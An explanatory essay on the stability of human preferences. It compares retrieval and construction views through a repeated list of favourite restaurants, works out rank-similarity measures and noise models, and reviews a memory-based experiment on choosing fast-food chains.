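# How stable are human preferences? Repeated lists of favourites and the construction of preference

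## The repeated-list test and two views of preference

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether or not the person has ever put it into words. Researchers can't observe preferences directly, so they collect stated preferences, which are the rankings, ratings or choices people give when asked. Standard economic theory treats these answers as reports of preferences that existed before the question. Since the 1970s, many psychologists who study decision making have argued instead that people often work out their answers when asked, from whatever they happen to remember and notice at the time, and may have had no preference before then.

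Asking someone for the same list of favourites twice is a cheap way to see what the dispute is about.

### How to run the test

In the repeated-list test, a person lists their ten favourite restaurants, best first, then dates the sheet and puts it somewhere they won't come across it. Four weeks later, without looking at the old list or trying to remember it, they write a new one from the same instruction and compare the two. Some restaurants may appear on only one list, and those on both may be ranked differently.

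It helps to keep the wording identical, to work from memory both times (without maps or old bookings), and to note which restaurants you visited in between. The four-week gap is a compromise, because after a day you would mostly be remembering your first list, and after five years half the restaurants might have closed.

A ranked list of ten favourites implies more preferences than it seems to. Suppose you know sixty restaurants well enough to have an opinion of them, which makes 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 possible pairs. The list orders the 45 pairs within the ten, and it also places each of the ten above each of the fifty you left off, which orders another 500. So most of the preferences it implies involve a restaurant that isn't on it, and you may not have thought of some of those restaurants while writing the list.

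Most people would probably expect their second list of favourite restaurants to look much like the first, with perhaps a swap near the bottom. Writing a list of favourites feels like stating a fact about oneself. If three restaurants have disappeared from the list and there is a new number two, that is odd, because the restaurants and the writer are the same, and the writer would have stood by the first list when it was written. It isn't obvious which list is right, or whether either is.

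### The retrieval view

The natural account of how people write such a list is the retrieval view, on which they have a stored ordering of options and report it when asked.

The idea comes from economics, where theorists usually assume that preferences are complete and transitive. The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) defines both terms in *The Construction of Preference*. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Someone who meets both conditions could rank every restaurant in town in a single list, with ties allowed.

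Both conditions concern a single moment, so for the second list to match the first, the ranking must also stay the same over time. The law professor Claire Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, describes fixed preferences as a complete and stable rank ordering that dictates one's choices. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, list stability and precision among the usual assumptions of formal models. Precision means that every option has an exact value. If the Thai place is worth 71.3 to you and the pizzeria 71.2, you rank the Thai place higher every time, despite the small gap.

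Most economists can use the ordering as an "as-if" description of how people choose, without believing that anyone has a list in their head. The retrieval view results from reading that description as a literal account of the mind.

The view that preferences exist before people are asked about them has a strict form and a looser one. Slovic opens with a story about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. One umpire calls pitches as they are, like a person who knows what he likes the way he knows the multiplication table. Another calls them as he sees them, which is more like taking a temperature, where there is a true value but the reading may be a bit off. Both believe the fact exists before the call. The third disagrees and says pitches "ain't nothing till I call them".

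### The construction view

Preference construction, as in the last umpire's approach, means forming a preference when asked, from the information, memories and cues available at the time. The view owes most to Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to it after finding that people would often choose one bet and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992) set out the constructive account in *Behavioral Decision Research*, a review of the field, and Slovic draws on them for the claim that people do not simply read their preferences off a "master list". In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue that consumers often lack well-defined preferences because their mental capacity is limited, so they construct preferences using strategies that vary with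 the task. The cues they use can also mislead them, a point Lichtenstein and Slovic make on the back cover of *The Construction of Preference*, a later book with the same title as Slovic's article.

Weber and Johnson's version is the most useful for a list written from memory. They treat a preference as a product of memory. In their account, people facing a choice ask themselves a series of questions (what do I like about this one? what's wrong with it?) and answer them from memory. The answers depend on the order of the questions and on accessibility, which is how easily something comes to mind. They describe a field experiment in a supermarket that played French music on some days and German music on others. Each country's wine sold better on the days its music played. The music accounted for almost a quarter of the variation in sales, and most shoppers denied that it had affected them.

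When you list your ten favourite restaurants, a few names come to mind at once, perhaps because you ate there recently. One noodle shop reminds you of another. You compare them on whatever you remember, such as the broth at one and a good evening with friends at another. You stop when you reach ten, and any restaurant that hasn't come to mind by then is left off, however much you like it.

The construction view is harder to apply to restaurants. Slovic makes the claim about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, and restaurants don't fit that description. Someone who has eaten at the same trattoria forty times presumably has a settled opinion of it. But the task of ranking restaurants is unfamiliar. Hardly anyone has ever needed to decide whether a trattoria is their sixth or seventh favourite, so even a person with firm opinions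 about every restaurant might have to invent much of the order.

The two views also imply different roles for the researcher. Slovic, quoting earlier work with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein, contrasts archaeologists, who uncover what is already there, with architects, who build something defensible. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, took up the building image and called for a "building code" for preference measurement. If they are right, the instruction at the top of the sheet helps produce the list.

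### What each view predicts for the second list

Under strict retrieval, the second list is identical to the first unless something changed the writer's mind in between. The looser form allows for response noise, which is random variation in answers around an unchanged preference. Any mismatches should then fall mostly among restaurants the writer likes about equally, and they should have no particular direction. If the same person wrote twenty lists, the average should converge on one ordering.

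On the construction view, the second list can differ from the first if the person's memories, the setting or the instructions have changed, and the differences should be in a predictable direction. Restaurants that recent events have brought to mind should move up or join the list, and others should drop off. Someone who makes both lists from much the same memories, in the same setting and with the same instructions, should produce much the same list.

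One pair of lists provides very little evidence about whether people retrieve stored preferences or construct them when asked. The lists could match because people constructed both from the same stable materials, or differ because people retrieved a stored ordering with some noise. A better test is to change something that should not affect a stored ordering, such as the order in which people receive information, and see whether their answers change.

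The test can also create a match. Weber and Johnson stress that remembering something changes the memory. In one study they cite, asking people once whether they intended to buy a personal computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months. Similarly, writing the first restaurant list might firm up a ranking that was vague beforehand, and the second list would then match that ranking.

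Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe existing and constructed preferences as two poles, with most researchers somewhere between them. Weber and Johnson say that people neither build preferences from scratch each time nor keep them unchanged. Researchers still disagree about how much of a given answer existed before the question was asked.

### Change, noise and fit

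People who discuss mismatched lists tend to run three questions together.

One question is whether the preference changed. Stability is how much the underlying preference stays the same over time. If you gave up meat in the second week and the steakhouse, which had been third, dropped off your list, your preference was unstable, but both lists were accurate when you wrote them.

Another question is whether the measure is reliable, meaning that it gives the same answer when the thing measured has not changed. If you like two noodle shops exactly as much in April as you did in March, but rank them in a different order, your ranking is not a perfectly reliable measure of how much you like them.

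Coherence is agreement among a person's preferences at one time. If on a single evening you would pick the Thai place over the pizzeria, the pizzeria over the tapas bar, and the tapas bar over the Thai place, your preferences form a cycle, and no ranking can represent them. The repeated-list test can't detect this, because a list always puts the restaurants in a single order. To find a cycle, you would have to ask about the restaurants in pairs.

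Preferences can be stable without being coherent, as when a person has the same preference cycle every month for years. Hill describes the opposite case, in which we may well have an ordering when we choose, but it belongs to that context and will almost certainly change. She adds that if people have only this kind of ordering, rational choice theory comes close to being a tautology. Constructed preferences need not be incoherent. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, argue that people must construct preferences at least some of the time and should be judged on whether they do so reasonably.

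Telling change from noise is the hard part in practice, including when the choices are serious. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), more than 400 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions spread over up to two weeks. When cases were repeated, they changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time on average. This instability rate doesn't by itself show whether anyone's moral views changed. Noise doesn't necessarily come from the questionnaire, either. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (2026), the political scientist Gary King attributes the instability to randomness in people themselves, rather than to respondents without preferences or researchers with flawed measures.

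### Where a mismatch can come from

At least eight things could make the second restaurant list differ from the first:

- Your taste changed, and rich food no longer appeals to you.
- You had a new meal somewhere in the four weeks, good or bad, and learned something from it.
- You forgot a restaurant that you still love.
- Several restaurants were nearly tied, so their order hung on almost nothing.
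- The question was ambiguous, and "favourite" meant a birthday dinner in March and a quick lunch in April.
- The context differed, since soup sounds better on a cold day.
- Your answer varied at random, for no reason that you or anyone else could find.
- You had no stored ordering beyond two or three clear favourites, and you made up the rest both times.

Only a changed taste or a new meal is plainly a change of preference. Forgetting and ambiguity are flaws in the test, and a slightly longer test would catch many of them. In *Supplementary Interviewing Techniques to Maximize Output in Free Listing Tasks*, Brewer (2002) notes that people listing items from memory often leave out ones they know. He reviews three remedies that each draw out substantially more items: a general prompt for more, reading the list back, and using the items already on it as cues. For the restaurants, you could finish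 the second list, compare it with the first, and ask whether you dropped each missing name or just didn't think of it. Naming an occasion in the instruction would remove most of the ambiguity.

The last item on the list is a different kind of case from the others. If the person had no order of preference, there was nothing to be stable or unstable, and it is a mistake to ask which of the two sheets is correct.

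### The nearest published evidence

No published study seems to have used exactly this test, in which people list their ten favourite restaurants in order, from memory, twice. The evidence must come from similar experiments in which people name a favourite, rank a fixed set of items again, or answer the same survey question some weeks later.

In *Short- and Long-Term Musical Preferences*, a study similar in spirit to the repeated-list test, Lamont and Webb (2010) had nine undergraduates keep a diary of their favourite pieces of music for a month. The favourites changed rapidly and depended heavily on context, and most of a day's favourites were pieces the student had heard that same day. This is what we would expect if people name whatever comes to mind most easily. But the sample was very small, and asking the students for a favourite every day may have encouraged them to give new answers.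 Their long-term favourites were associated with intense emotional events in their lives.

*A New Framework for Understanding Memories and Preference for Music* (Lamont and Loveday, 2020) distinguishes liking one piece more than another at a given moment from taste, the pattern of a person's likings over longer periods. The same distinction applies to food. A person's two lists of favourite restaurants could share only half their names and still both consist almost entirely of cheap noodle shops, which would suggest that their taste was stable even though their preferences had changed.

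The other similar case is the BBC radio programme *Desert Island Discs*, on which each guest picks eight records to take to a desert island. The Alan Turing Institute's *Desert Island Discs* (2022) reports that 241 of the programme's 2,950 guests between 1942 and 2021 appeared more than once, so the archive is a large accidental collection of repeated lists. It matches the restaurant test only loosely, because guests can look up their earlier choices, are telling their life story to an audience, and single out one favourite without ranking the rest. Lamont and Loveday report that guests gave a personal memory as the reason for more than half of their choices, and they wonder whether people pick songs from their youth simply because those come to mind more easily.

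Appearances can also be decades apart. Cliff Richard chose "Rock Around the Clock" as his favourite in 1960, aged 20. In 2020 he chose "It Is Well", a recording on which he sings and which did not exist in 1960. He also chose a different book, but asked for a guitar as his luxury both times.

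## Scoring two lists, and what noise alone would produce

Suppose someone takes the repeated-list test and writes these two lists, with a letter standing for each restaurant:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week 1 | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| Week 5 | B | A | D | C | K | E | L | G | M | F |

The same four restaurants fill the top four places, but A and B have swapped, and so have C and D. K, L and M have replaced H, I and J. Most people would call the lists fairly similar, but their similarity score can range from 0.45 to 0.89, depending on the measure.

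### Counting shared restaurants

The simplest measure is overlap, which is 7/10 here because seven of the ten restaurants are on both lists. The Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared restaurants by the number of distinct restaurants across the two lists, which gives 7/13 = 0.54. For two lists of ten, both measures give the same information on different scales. The Jaccard figure is lower because each replacement adds a name to the total.

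Whether seven shared restaurants is a lot depends on how many the person knows. If they know sixty and pick ten at random each time, the two lists will share 10 × 10 / 60 ≈ 1.7 on average, so seven is far above chance. If they know only twelve, any two lists of ten must share at least eight.

Neither number reflects the order of the items. In *Comparing Top k Lists*, Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) wanted to compare the first pages of results from different search engines. They point out that if you only count shared items, a top ten and its reverse are rated very close.

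### Comparing the order

The usual tool for comparing orders is a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. To use one here, you have to cross out the six restaurants that are on only one list. That leaves A B C D E F G in week 1 and B A D C E G F in week 5.

Kendall's tau is based on pairs. Seven restaurants make 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs, and three of them are reversed (A and B, C and D, F and G). Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number reversed, divided by the total:

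(18 - 3) / 21 = 0.71

Spearman's rho is based on how far each restaurant moved. With the seven renumbered from 1 to 7, E stays put and the other six move one place each, so the squared moves add up to 6. For n items the formula is:

1 - 6 × (sum of squared moves) / (n(n² - 1)) = 1 - 36/336 = 0.89

Rho is higher than tau because it squares each change in rank, so small moves add little to the sum. A single restaurant falling from first to seventh would add 36.

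Both figures leave out much of the change between the lists. K's arrival in fifth place, above E, affects neither. F fell from sixth to tenth, but after the crossing out it seems to have slipped by one place. If only A and B had survived, still in that order, tau and rho would both be 1, even though eight of the ten restaurants had been replaced.

You can't put the missing restaurants back in, because K has no rank in week 1, when it was either somewhere below tenth or forgotten. Giving all the missing restaurants joint last place can make rho misleading. This pair of lists gets a plausible 0.63, but two lists with no restaurants in common would get -0.86, close to the -1 of a fully reversed ranking, even though the person might like all twenty restaurants about equally. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, count tau and rho among the measures that can't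 compare lists with only some items in common.

### A distance for top-ten lists

Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar adapted Kendall's approach to lists like these. They take every pair of restaurants that appears anywhere, which here is 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs, and add a penalty when the two lists disagree about the order. There are four cases:

- Both restaurants are on both lists. The penalty is 1 if their order is reversed, which happens three times.
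- One restaurant is on both lists and the other is on only one. The missing restaurant must have ranked below the ten, so the order is known. K beats E, G and F in week 5 but ranked below them in week 1. L does the same to G and F, and M to F, for a total of 6. H, I and J were already below the seven shared restaurants in week 1, so they add nothing.
- The restaurants are on one list each, like H and K. H ranked higher in week 1 and K in week 5, which is a definite reversal. There are 3 × 3 = 9 of these.
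- Both restaurants are on the same list and missing from the other, like H and I. Nobody knows how the person would have ordered them on the other occasion. The user picks a penalty between 0 and 1 for each of these six pairs.

The total is 18 if that last penalty is 0 and 21 if it is one half, which Fagin and colleagues call the neutral choice. With a penalty of one half, identical lists score 0 and lists with nothing in common score 145. Of the 18 definite penalties, 15 come from pairs that are not included in tau.

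When you compare three lists with this measure, the distance from the first to the third can be greater than the distances from first to second and second to third added together. Their other adaptation avoids this problem and is easier to do by hand. You put every restaurant missing from a list in eleventh place on that list, then add up how many places each restaurant moved. The total here is 28, compared with 110 for two lists with nothing in common.

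Both distances give a swap at the top the same weight as a swap at the bottom. That seems wrong for favourites, since people probably care more about which restaurant is first than about which is ninth.

### Measures that favour the top

Average overlap deals with this by counting shared restaurants at every depth. You compare the top ones, then the top twos, and so on down to the full lists:

| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
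| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Proportion | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The mean of the proportions is 0.71, which matches tau only by coincidence. A restaurant near the top counts at almost every depth, and one in tenth place counts only once.

Average overlap weights the top of the list quite heavily. Swapping A and B lowers the average by 0.10, and swapping C and D lowers it by 0.03. Reversing F and G has no effect, because both are already in the week 1 list at the depth where either first appears in the week 5 list. *Sequential rank agreement methods for comparison of ranked lists* (2015) criticises average overlap for this sensitivity to single items at the top. If someone's two favourites are practically tied, their order could change by chance and lower the score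 by 0.10.

Rank-biased overlap, from Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, uses the same proportions but lets you choose how steeply the weights fall. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the proportions at each depth, and b is a number between 0 and 1 called the persistence, the score is:

(1 - b) × (A₁ + bA₂ + b²A₃ + ...)

With b = 0.9, each depth gets 90% of the weight of the one above. Adding up the ten depths gives 0.45, which looks low, but the sum is meant to go on forever and the first ten depths carry only 65% of the weight, so even two identical lists would score 0.65 if you stopped at ten. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a paper about measuring visibility in AI search results, describes the same problem for lists of five, where a perfect match scores only about 0.41. If you assume that agreement stays at 0.7 below tenth place instead of stopping there,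 the example scores 0.69.

That assumption treats each list as the top of a longer ranking. People have such a ranking if the retrieval view is right, but on the construction view there may be nothing below tenth place to compare.

The score also depends on b. *Finding Influential Bloggers* (2015) uses 0.85. At 0.5, half the weight is on first place, and the example scores 0.45, even with the assumption about lower ranks. It would have scored 0.95 if A and B had kept their places. So anyone who reports a rank-biased overlap should state b, and ideally choose it before seeing the lists.

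The measure has been popular with people who study search engines, but at least one study has applied it to food. In *The nature and evolution of online food preferences*, Wagner, Singer and Strohmaier (2014) used the server logs of a large Austrian recipe site to rank recipes by number of visits on each day of the week and in each month. The rankings were fairly stable from one weekday to the next and shifted at the weekend. They changed a lot from month to month, except for stretches in winter.

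These rankings come from crowds, though, so a recipe can rise because different people visited the site, even if nobody's taste changed. It could also keep its place while thousands of people stopped liking it and thousands of others started. And looking up a recipe for roast pork on a Sunday isn't the same as calling it a favourite.

### What fixed tastes with noise would produce

You can't tell from any of these scores why two lists differ. To judge whether three reversed pairs out of 21 is a lot, you need to know how many to expect from someone whose tastes haven't changed.

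The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the standard model for this in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started by observing that people don't always give the same answer when they compare the same two things, such as weights, shades of grey or handwriting samples, on different occasions. He proposed that each item produces a reaction that fluctuates around a usual value, and that people report whichever item has the higher value at that moment.

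Applied to restaurants, each one has a fixed value to you, and what you feel when you write the list is that value plus some response noise. Say A is better than B by an amount d, and the noise for each restaurant is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. The difference between the two felt values then has a mean of d. Its variance is s² + s², so its standard deviation is s√2. You rank A above B whenever the difference is positive, which has probability:

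p = Φ(d / (s√2))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

A and B are reversed if you put A higher in the first list and B higher in the second, or the other way round. If the noise on the two occasions is independent, each of these has probability p(1 - p), so the chance of a reversal is 2p(1 - p).

| True gap d | Chance of ranking A above B | Chance that two lists disagree |
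| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5s | 64% | 46% |
| 1s | 76% | 36% |
| 2s | 92% | 14% |
| 3s | 98% | 3% |

I think most people would find these numbers surprisingly high.

If a person's underlying preference for A over B stays fixed at one standard deviation of the noise, their two lists will still order A and B differently more than a third of the time.

The same arithmetic works for a whole list. Suppose someone ranks seven restaurants twice, and each is better than the next by s. Six pairs are one step apart, five are two steps apart, and so on. Adding up the chances of a reversal across all 21 pairs gives an average of 3.1 reversed pairs. The example has three, all between neighbours, which is what fixed tastes would produce. Thurstone notes in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* that when people rank ten to twenty items, one step in rank is a small difference in value, and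 can be much smaller than the noise. Reordering among close items is therefore no evidence of a change in taste.

K is harder to explain as noise. To miss the first list, K had to feel worse than J, and to come fifth on the second, it had to feel better than E, which is five steps above J. With steps of size s, the chance of both is below one in 600 for any single restaurant, wherever its true value lies. If the steps were half that size, the chance could be as high as one in 28, but then you would expect about six reversals among the seven shared restaurants instead of three. One pair of lists can't show whether noise was the cause, and dozens of restaurants could have made the jump, which raises the chance that one of them would. Still, a good meal at K in week 3 or having forgotten K in week 1 seems a better explanation than noise.

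The model makes some assumptions that are doubtful for restaurants, such as that the noise for A is unrelated to the noise for B. Thurstone points out that someone in a generous mood may rate both items higher, and then much of the noise cancels out. If the noise for A and the noise for B have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a reversal at a gap of 1s falls from 36% to 27%. Contrast has the opposite effect, because one item looking unusually good makes the other look worse.

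Another assumption is that your judgements of all the restaurants are equally noisy, but your judgement of a place you went to once, two years ago, is presumably noisier than your judgement of your local trattoria. The noise also has to be independent between occasions, which it isn't for people who remember their first list, so they will produce fewer reversals than the table shows.

A bigger limitation is that the model measures d in units of the noise, and we can usually estimate d only from how often people reverse themselves. So you can fit almost any single reversal rate by picking a suitable gap. The 6 to 20% of answers that changed in the kidney study would correspond to gaps from 2.6s down to 1.7s. An instability rate of 23%, one estimate for survey questions, would correspond to a gap of about 1.6s if the questions had two options. These fits show only that noise could explain the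 reversals.

The model also doesn't specify where the noise comes from. Someone who builds a preference from whichever three meals they happen to remember would also give answers that scatter around an average, and the model would fit those answers just as well. But it can't produce the systematic shift that the construction view predicts when the setting changes.

Allowing ties would avoid some of the noise, since people who like F and G equally wouldn't have to rank one above the other. Corsi and Urbano explain that a tie can mean either that the items really share a rank or that they have a strict order we don't know. In the second case, they average the agreement over every possible way of breaking the ties. They also show that breaking ties by an arbitrary rule, such as document ID, inflates the similarity between lists, because the rule puts tied items in the same order both times.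 A person who always breaks ties alphabetically would likewise look more consistent than they are.

### Why three occasions can do what two can't

Noise and real change both make a second set of answers differ from the first, and with only two sets you can't tell how much of the difference is due to each. The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 that a third set can separate them.

His method needs scores for the same items each time, so it can't use lists whose restaurants change. Suppose a person rates the same sixty restaurants out of 100 in weeks 1, 5 and 9. Let r₁₂ be the correlation between the ratings in weeks 1 and 5, r₂₃ the correlation between weeks 5 and 9, and r₁₃ the correlation between weeks 1 and 9. Valera (1991) gives the derivation in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*. In the model, each correlation is the reliability of the ratings multiplied by the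 stability of the true values, which is the correlation between the true values on the two occasions.

Suppose r₁₂ is 0.72. The ratings could have a reliability of 0.72 and measure perfectly stable tastes, or they could be perfectly reliable and measure tastes with a stability of 0.72. Reliability could also be 0.80 and stability 0.90, or the reverse. Two sets of ratings, however carefully collected, give only one equation for these two unknowns, so they can't separate reliability from stability.

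With three occasions there are three equations. If R is the reliability, and S₁₂ and S₂₃ are the stabilities over the two intervals, then:

- r₁₂ = R × S₁₂
- r₂₃ = R × S₂₃
- r₁₃ = R × S₁₂ × S₂₃

Multiply the first two together and divide by the last, and both stabilities cancel:

R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

It works because change accumulates and noise doesn't. If the person's tastes were fixed and the ratings were merely noisy, weeks 1 and 9 would correlate as well as weeks 1 and 5, at 0.72. If the ratings were perfect and all the differences were real change, r₁₃ would drop to 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52. Suppose it is actually 0.65. Then:

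R = 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.65 = 0.80

The stability from week 1 to week 9 is r₁₃ / R = 0.65 / 0.7975 = 0.815. So in this example there was both noise and some real change, but the true values in week 9 still strongly resembled those in week 1.

Valera gives a case where the distinction matters. Seventy-four adults took a knowledge test before a three-day training course on family planning, straight afterwards, and six months later. The first two sets of scores correlated at only 0.59, which would normally suggest a poor test. But Heise's method put the reliability at 0.98. The correlation was low because people had learned different amounts.

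The method rests on several assumptions:

- The ratings are equally reliable on every occasion. A later version by Wiley and Wiley requires only that the amount of error is the same.
- The errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other. If you remember the 85 you gave the noodle shop last time and write it again, you repeat the old error as well.
- The true values in week 9 depend on those in week 1 only through those in week 5. Tastes can drift, but they can't have a tendency to return to where they were.

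The last assumption is a problem for food. Suppose weeks 1 and 9 are cold and week 5 is hot, so ratings of soup places fall and then recover. The ratings from weeks 1 and 9 might correlate at 0.80 with each other but only 0.72 with those from week 5. The formula then gives a stability of 0.80 / 0.72 = 1.11 for each interval, but a correlation can't exceed 1. Valera got a stability above 1 from real data, on one of two attitude scales given to thirty students, though with so few people that could easily be chance.

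Even when the assumptions hold, small differences in the correlations can change the estimates considerably. If the other two correlations are both 0.72, an r₁₃ of 0.60 implies a stability of 0.69 from the first to the third occasion, while an r₁₃ of 0.70 implies 0.95. A difference of 0.10 in one correlation therefore changes the conclusion from substantial change to hardly any. Coenders and colleagues (1999), in *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, show that the reliability estimates can vary greatly from sample to sample, especially when stability is low, and that even minor departures from the assumed pattern of change can bias them badly.

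Survey researchers use the method anyway, with much larger samples. In *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, Hout and Hastings (2012) applied a version of it to 265 questions from the long-running American General Social Survey. They estimated a reliability above 0.85 for 80 of the questions and between 0.70 and 0.85 for another 84. Hout and Hastings (2016) warn that the recession of 2007 to 2009 may have made some questions look unreliable because people's circumstances had changed. Someone who lost a job before the second interview and found another before the third gave three accurate answers, but in the model, a change that reverses itself is hard to distinguish from noise.

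## Naming a favourite fast-food chain from memory or from a menu

Thurstone's model works for a list of favourites only if the person writing it compares every restaurant they know, which is unlikely when they write from memory. An experiment on fast food and five other categories shows how much difference forgetting can make.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval-constrained valuation*, asked 2,811 people to imagine they were shopping and to choose one item to buy. The categories were fast-food chains, running shoes, fruit, green vegetables, fish for dinner and salad dressing. Some people chose from a menu of 12 to 14 items, and others typed their answer into an empty box. Nobody had a time limit. For fast food and running shoes, participants entered a draw for a $20 gift card from the brand they had chosen, so they had some reason to name one they wanted.

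When people named their favourite fast-food chain from memory, 30% said McDonald's, but this fell to 15% when they had a menu, with the difference going to chains such as In-N-Out and Chick-fil-A. These figures come from *How imperfect memory causes poor choices* (Blanding, 2021), the University of California's own article about the experiment.

### Why a short menu can't explain the gap

The menu left out most of the fast-food chains in America, but those omissions don't explain the gap, because they would push McDonald's share the other way.

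Suppose people without a menu consider every chain and name the one they like best. Someone whose favourite is McDonald's will choose it in either group, because it is on the menu. Someone whose favourite is a small local chain that isn't on the menu will name it when there is no menu, but otherwise has to pick another chain, possibly McDonald's. So a short menu may raise McDonald's share but can't lower it.

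Random variation in people's answers doesn't change this. Even if people's liking for each chain fluctuates, anyone who likes McDonald's best of all chains at a given moment also likes it best of those on the menu. Careless clicking could lower McDonald's share by spreading answers evenly over the menu, but then the least popular chains should have gained the most, and Chick-fil-A is not unpopular.

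Forgetting does fit these results. A person who prefers Chick-fil-A but doesn't think of it will name the best chain they do think of, and hardly anyone forgets McDonald's. Seeing Chick-fil-A on the menu reminds them of it.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave a separate group of 256 people 45 or 60 seconds to list as many items in a category as they could. This measures how easily items come to mind, without asking anyone what they like. In all six categories, the items that did better without a menu, such as McDonald's, apples and salmon, tended to be the ones this group recalled more often.

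The experiment compared two groups, and each person answered either from memory or from a menu, not both. If the two groups had similar tastes, at least 15 people in every 100 would name McDonald's from memory but pick another chain from the menu. The data can't show who these people are, or whether they would name McDonald's again a month later.

### A model with a memory part and a value part

Zhang and colleagues then tried to predict the answers people gave without a menu, using only the other two groups.

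The listing task was the basis for a model of memory in which recall is a random walk through a network of associations. The walk starts at the name of the category and steps from chain to chain. The chance of a step from Wendy's to Burger King depends on how often people listed Burger King straight after Wendy's. The chains that the walk reaches make up a remembered set, m, which a person chooses from as they would from a menu.

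They used the choices from the printed menu to estimate a value, U, for each chain. If a person has the set m in mind, the chance that they choose chain i from it is:

P(i | m) = e^U(i) / (sum of e^U(j) for every chain j in m)

The two parts combine like this:

P(i) ∝ sum over all possible sets m of P(m) × P(i | m)

To calculate the overall chance that someone chooses chain i, you take each set of chains they might remember, multiply the chance of remembering exactly that set by the chance of choosing i from it, and add up the results. There are too many possible sets to work through by hand, so the researchers simulated 10,000 walks.

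A made-up example with two chains shows how the pattern arises. McDonald's has a value of 1 and Chick-fil-A has a value of 2. A person with both in mind chooses McDonald's with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39) = 27%. If everyone remembers McDonald's but only 60% remember Chick-fil-A, McDonald's share without a menu is 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 1 = 56%. Its share roughly doubles even though people value each chain the same as before.

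### How well the model predicted the answers

The table gives R², the share of the variation in people's choices that the predictions accounted for. A perfect prediction would score 1.

| Information used | Average over six categories | Fast food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory and value | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Value only | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Memory only | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The combined model's results are impressive because the researchers didn't adjust it to fit the answers they were predicting. Its lowest score in any category was 0.87. It predicted the order of the items and roughly the right percentages.

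The McDonald's result probably overstates how much forgetting matters in other categories. Memory alone predicted fast-food answers much better than value alone did, but across all six categories value was the better predictor.

A cruder theory is that people name whatever comes to mind first. This theory scored 0.22 on average, but its scores varied so much between categories that it must have done worse than guessing the average in at least one of them. Another possibility is that memory and value compete, with some answers coming from one and some from the other. Two models of this kind scored 0.67 and 0.77.

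Being easy to remember helps an item only when people forget something they like more, so simply adding memory to value doesn't work. For example, people recalled Adidas running shoes nearly as often as Nike, but only Nike was chosen much more often without a menu than with one. Someone who remembers Adidas has usually remembered Nike too, and most people who have both in mind choose Nike.

The researchers also scanned the brains of 28 people as they did all three tasks. When people chose without a menu, regions associated with memory retrieval were more active than when they chose from one, and regions associated with valuation were more active than when they only listed items. These results fit the model, but the same regions do many other things, so the choice data are the stronger evidence.

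The model would need some changes before anyone could use it for a list of favourite restaurants. It assumes people share similar associations, which is reasonable for national chains but less so for the places one person has eaten at in one town. Zhang and colleagues also didn't study how people update their options when they make the same decision repeatedly.

Their model gives little evidence about whether people construct their preferences. It keeps the value of each chain fixed and varies only which chains a person thinks of, so it is close to the retrieval view, with the addition that people fail to recall some chains. But the values are averages over a large group who were looking at a menu, and those people could have worked out their answers on the spot.

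### Changing what people remember

If forgetting affects choices, then reminding people of a brand should change what they choose even if they like it no better. *Recall and Consumer Consideration Sets* (Nedungadi, 1990) tested this in two experiments, three decades before the McDonald's experiment. Nedungadi varied how easily brands came to mind and measured which ones people recalled, considered and chose, and how they evaluated them. This could change people's choices without changing their evaluations. He concluded that people choose a brand from memory only if they recall it and don't recall one they prefer.

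Jones and Fazio, in *Consumer Choice Behavior*, give the example of someone who decides to order a pizza. If the first pizzeria they think of sounds good and is easy to order from, they order from it and never think of the others, though they might have been happier with another pizzeria. This can still be rational, since a slightly better pizza may not be worth another five minutes of thought.

Jones and Fazio also point out that the link between a category and its members can be much stronger in one direction than the other. The name Rutherford B. Hayes makes many people think of US presidents, but few people asked to name presidents come up with Hayes. Similarly, you might recognise a restaurant's name immediately and remember a wonderful dinner there, yet never think of it when asked for your favourites. Nordfält, Hjalmarsson and colleagues, in *Measuring Consideration Sets through Recall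 or Recognition*, likewise found that the sets of brands 670 households would consider were larger when measured by recognition than by recall.

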